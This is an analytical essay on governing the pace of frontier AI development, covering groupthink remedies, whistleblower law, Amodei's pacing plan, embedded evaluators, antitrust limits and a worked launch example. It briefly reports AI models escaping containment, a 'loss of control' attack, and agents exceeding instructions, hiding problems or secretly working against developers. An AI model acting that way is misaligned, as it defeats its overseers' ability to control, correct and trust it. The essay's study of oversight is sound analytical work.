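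The way OpenAI's pauses ended is more consistent with a race. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired its isolation and monitoring, which engineers could do within weeks. It did not wait for a full solution to alignment, which Pachocki doesn't think any lab has. A company that feared falling behind would resume at much the same point, rather than wait for a solution that might take years.

Mistaken beliefs also explain part of what happened. OpenAI had trusted containment that didn't hold, and it changed course after July without waiting for its rivals. A model got out again in September, after the company had strengthened its defences, so it was probably still too optimistic about them. A shared rule on the speed of development would not have corrected that mistake, although more time might have helped OpenAI find it.

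OpenAI could have cancelled GPT-6.1 to avoid losing customers, even if competitive pressure had not changed. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions or hide problems. Businesses pay for this kind of safety even when AI developers are competing, so OpenAI risked losing sales by releasing GPT-6.1. It could also wait because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market.

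The written policies were a poor guide to what the companies did. OpenAI had reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival was careless, and Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, yet both stopped some training in 2026 without an agreement that bound their rivals. But public decisions are a biased sample. A company gains credit by announcing that it stopped a dangerous run but has no reason to announce that it shortened a test, so cases like GPT-4o become public only when employees disclose them.

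## Measures that act on each cause

An employee who thinks a launch is unsafe can object in a meeting, report the danger to someone outside the company, or resign. A company that makes it easier to object and report may get a better estimate of the danger. But its rivals might still launch first, and that problem calls for a rule that applies to all of them or a change in what each company stands to lose.

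### Getting doubts into the meeting

Janis recommended several procedures for preventing groupthink. Leaders should keep their preferences to themselves at first and ask every member to act as a critic. Separate groups should work on the same question, and members should talk to trusted colleagues elsewhere in the organisation and invite experts to challenge the plan. At each meeting, one person should play devil's advocate. After reaching a provisional decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to discuss any remaining doubts.

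Kennedy did some of this during the Cuban missile crisis. He stayed away from several meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely, and they split into subgroups to work out competing plans. One success can't show which procedure helped, or whether any did. Janis's advice to leaders has the best experimental support. In experiments, groups considered less once a directive leader had announced a solution.

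In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments on devil's advocates. Participants who received an expert's recommended plan along with a critique of it generally made better decisions than those who received only the plan. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions.

A colleague who sincerely disagrees may achieve more than one assigned to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 with small groups in which one member argued against the majority. Some groups had a sincere dissenter, while in others everyone knew that the experimenters had assigned the role. The researchers also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. A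 related experiment by Nemeth suggested that an assigned critic can even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold.

Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, and Nemeth compared an assigned critic with one who really disagreed, so both findings can be right. For an AI company, this suggests that employees with real doubts are more useful than an assigned critic. If the most worried employees have already left, the company has to assign a critic or bring one in.

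Managers can also run a premortem, in which a team imagines that the launch has already gone badly wrong and writes down why. Nobody has to attack the plan, because everyone starts by assuming it failed. The technique draws on a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an outcome described as certain than for one described as uncertain. Whether the outcome was set in the future or the past made little difference. The researchers counted reasons but did not test whether they were correct, so the study does not support the common claim that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of a failure.

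All these procedures act on what people believe. Even so, six of ten managers might say openly that a model is dangerous and still vote to release it, because a rival would otherwise take their customers. In Bénabou's model, people whose fate depends heavily on others can even respond to a more serious warning with denial, so the procedures probably work best in a company that can delay a release without losing its customers.

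### Protection for people who report a danger

A protected reporting channel helps employees who see a danger but fear for their jobs. It helps less against groupthink as Janis defined it, because employees who have come to believe in the plan don't see a danger to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter.

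These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who hears about a worrying test may have to rely on more general whistleblower law. A feeling that the company is moving too fast may be too vague to count as a specific danger. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist. A report can't stop a launch by itself, since the law gives the state no power to block a model. The law also limits fines to $1 million per violation.

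Anonymity is also hard to preserve when only four people know about a test result. American aviation partly solves this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns, and the regulator generally does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them. An independent body could do the same for several AI developers, which would make it harder to guess who had reported what.

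In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both houses of Congress might support federal whistleblower protections for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, whose duties would include reporting incidents and helping to assess how each company trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. The steps can overlap, and Amodei stresses that slowing development does not mean halting all training.

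The second step could be a capability checkpoint, an example given in *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. If a model's success rate at breaking into software without help exceeded a set level, its developer would have to pass alignment tests before continuing. Developers could also limit the computing power used in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a related scheme. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only once they had adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models. The notifications would also help against information cascades, because rivals would learn when a company held a model back.

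The heads of other companies accepted much less than the whole plan. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to let evaluators in. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he endorsed no specific policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would not change decisions about training and internal use, which are the least checked.

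Mark Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the plan. According to Clubic's French article *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His argument does not cover harm to people who are not customers.

Governments were even less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

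| Step | Who accepted it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to four pilot assessments |
| Joint limits on pace | Altman in principle, if rivals also slow down | No known agreement |
| International coordination | Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted a slowdown | A US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents |

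Amodei followed this with five principles for American legislation in November. Two of them limit speed directly. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and regulators could block training or use if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, points out that Anthropic's own 14-day trial is much shorter. The race models predict this difference. If developers are about three months apart, a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, whereas a common rule would delay its rivals too.

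Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than pacing and have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would apply no matter how good safeguards became, while pacing allows progress to continue as safeguards improve.

### How much evaluators can see

As well as correcting mistaken beliefs inside a company, embedded evaluators could help rivals to trust one another's promises to slow down.

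The outside evaluator METR has the strongest terms so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

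OpenAI's four assessors work under tighter limits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will study.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
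| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
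| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro quotes the company as saying that assessors can use some of the same internal resources as its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The terms support his argument, because they don't let an Apollo assessor choose whom to ask about a strange result, as an employee usually can.

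The choice of interviewees matters most for detecting groupthink or hidden doubts. If 60% of a team opposed a launch but the company let evaluators speak only to supporters, they would report a consensus that did not exist. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Outside investigators also need enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

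Evaluators also need income. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. On the day Anthropic announced this, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should do no other significant business with frontier developers and that their pay should not depend on what they find. METR takes no money from AI companies. Critics still question its independence because some of its past funding came from a group whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

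Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding would only report. None of these arrangements appears to let an evaluator delay a launch.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, such as price-fixing and bare agreements between rivals to limit output. A good purpose is no defence for these. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

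If several developers promised each other to slow down, antitrust regulators could see the promise as simply an agreement to limit output. The developers could much more easily defend a promise to fund safety research together while each company set its own schedule. Developers that want to cooperate therefore have a reason to start with shared tests and research, which might delay some launches without any agreement to delay them.

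The US Supreme Court has been sceptical of the claim that competition itself is dangerous. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and defended the ban by arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected that defence in 1978.

Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects limits that serve a legitimate joint project.

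AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former officials who doubt that the companies need one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

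These views leave open the hardest case, which is whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but Mondaq's analysis notes that this statement doesn't settle the question. A developer could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Until a company brings him a specific plan, it is hard to tell how much of the obstacle to coordination is legal.

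A statute would avoid most of this problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat here is anything that keeps new competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative adds that new companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and that freely available models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

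In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is winning it.

The form of the limit determines who benefits. If every company had to halve its speed, the leaders would stay in front for longer. If the rule stopped companies only at a certain level of capability, those below it could catch up while the leaders waited. A rule that applies only to very large training runs would spare most small companies, but it would bind them once they became serious challengers. The danger of protecting incumbents is therefore a good reason to keep the leading companies from writing the rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule.

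Cooperation on safety can also make products less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak standard and promise not to exceed it. An agreement avoids this if it sets a minimum and leaves each company free to be more careful.

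### What binds developers now

The White House accord of September 2026 is the broadest commitment so far. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into systems they have no permission to enter.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
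- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent board members oversees them and receives reports.

The layers act mainly on belief, because each gives another group a chance to notice a mistake. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, and companies will work out standards in regular meetings. Mascellino (2026) stresses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its promises could put the public at risk.

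State law is binding but narrower. New York has disclosure rules like California's, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also recommends mandatory outside reviews. Illinois has an audit law. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can't correct a framework that is too weak, and an annual audit may come months after a launch.

Companies can also write one document for the law and another for themselves. According to thezvi, Anthropic did this when it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He worries that a developer could game mandatory risk reports in the same way.

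Lawsuits may add more pressure than audits. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". According to ITPro, he also accused OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If California wins a large penalty, other developers will have to take more of the harm they might cause into account.

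New federal limits are unlikely to come quickly. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as requiring developers to protect model weights from theft before they train more powerful models.

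### One launch with a rival a month behind

In an example with invented numbers, a company plans to release a model next week, but 60% of the staff who worked on it privately think it should wait two months for better monitoring. A rival will have a similar model in a month. Waiting would cost the company $400 million in delayed income and, if the rival launched first, another $2 billion in lost customers. A serious accident would cost it $20 billion.

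The managers put the chance of an accident at 1.5% now and 0.5% after two months. The worried staff put it at 6% now and 1% after two months. Each group thinks a three-week delay would achieve half of its expected reduction in risk.

| Choice, in billions of dollars | Cost to the company | Expected saving if the managers are right | Expected saving if the staff are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three weeks and still launch first | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
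| Wait two months while the rival launches | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wait two months under a rule that also delays the rival by two months | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The managers see no reason to wait in any of these cases. If they accepted the staff's estimate, they would delay by three weeks, but they still wouldn't wait two months while the rival went ahead.

**Better deliberation.** A premortem, or a round of anonymous written estimates before anyone speaks, could reveal the majority's view and lead to the three-week delay. The majority may be wrong, since 60 people who read the same alarming test result have only one piece of evidence between them, but the managers would at least have to examine the majority's view.

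**Whistleblower protection.** If the managers ignored the result, a safety employee in California could report it to the attorney general without losing their job. The state could investigate but not stop the launch, and a $1 million fine is far smaller than the $2.4 billion cost of waiting. The protection would have its main effect before any report was made, if managers took an objection more seriously because they knew the employee could report it outside the company.

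**Embedded evaluators and the accord.** Evaluators who interview staff privately would probably discover the majority's view, and could warn the board committee required by the accord. The committee could order a delay, but its members answer for the same company and face the same payoffs, so they would also have a commercial reason to stop at three weeks. A critical public report could change that incentive if it drove away enough customers.

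**Liability.** A three-week delay already achieves half the improvement at little cost. So even if the company accepted the staff's estimate, it would wait two months alone only if it expected an accident to cost it more than about $90 billion. On the managers' estimate, the threshold would be about $450 billion. Heavier liability could therefore persuade a company to wait when discussion could not, but only if the company can pay and believes the danger is real.

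**An agreement with the rival.** If the managers accepted the staff's estimate, a two-month delay at both companies would suit them. But a private agreement on launch dates is the kind competition law treats most harshly, and the rival could gain by breaking it. Evaluators inside both companies could reveal a breach, though perhaps too late to prevent it.

**A common rule.** A law could impose the two-month delay on both companies, even if the managers still believed their own lower estimate. But that belief would give them a reason to lobby against the law, and legislators who trusted their figures might set a shorter delay. If the rival were in a country the law didn't cover, waiting would again cost $2.4 billion.

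Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait applies to using a model to improve its successors, so it would not delay this release. It would slow both this developer's next model and its rival's.
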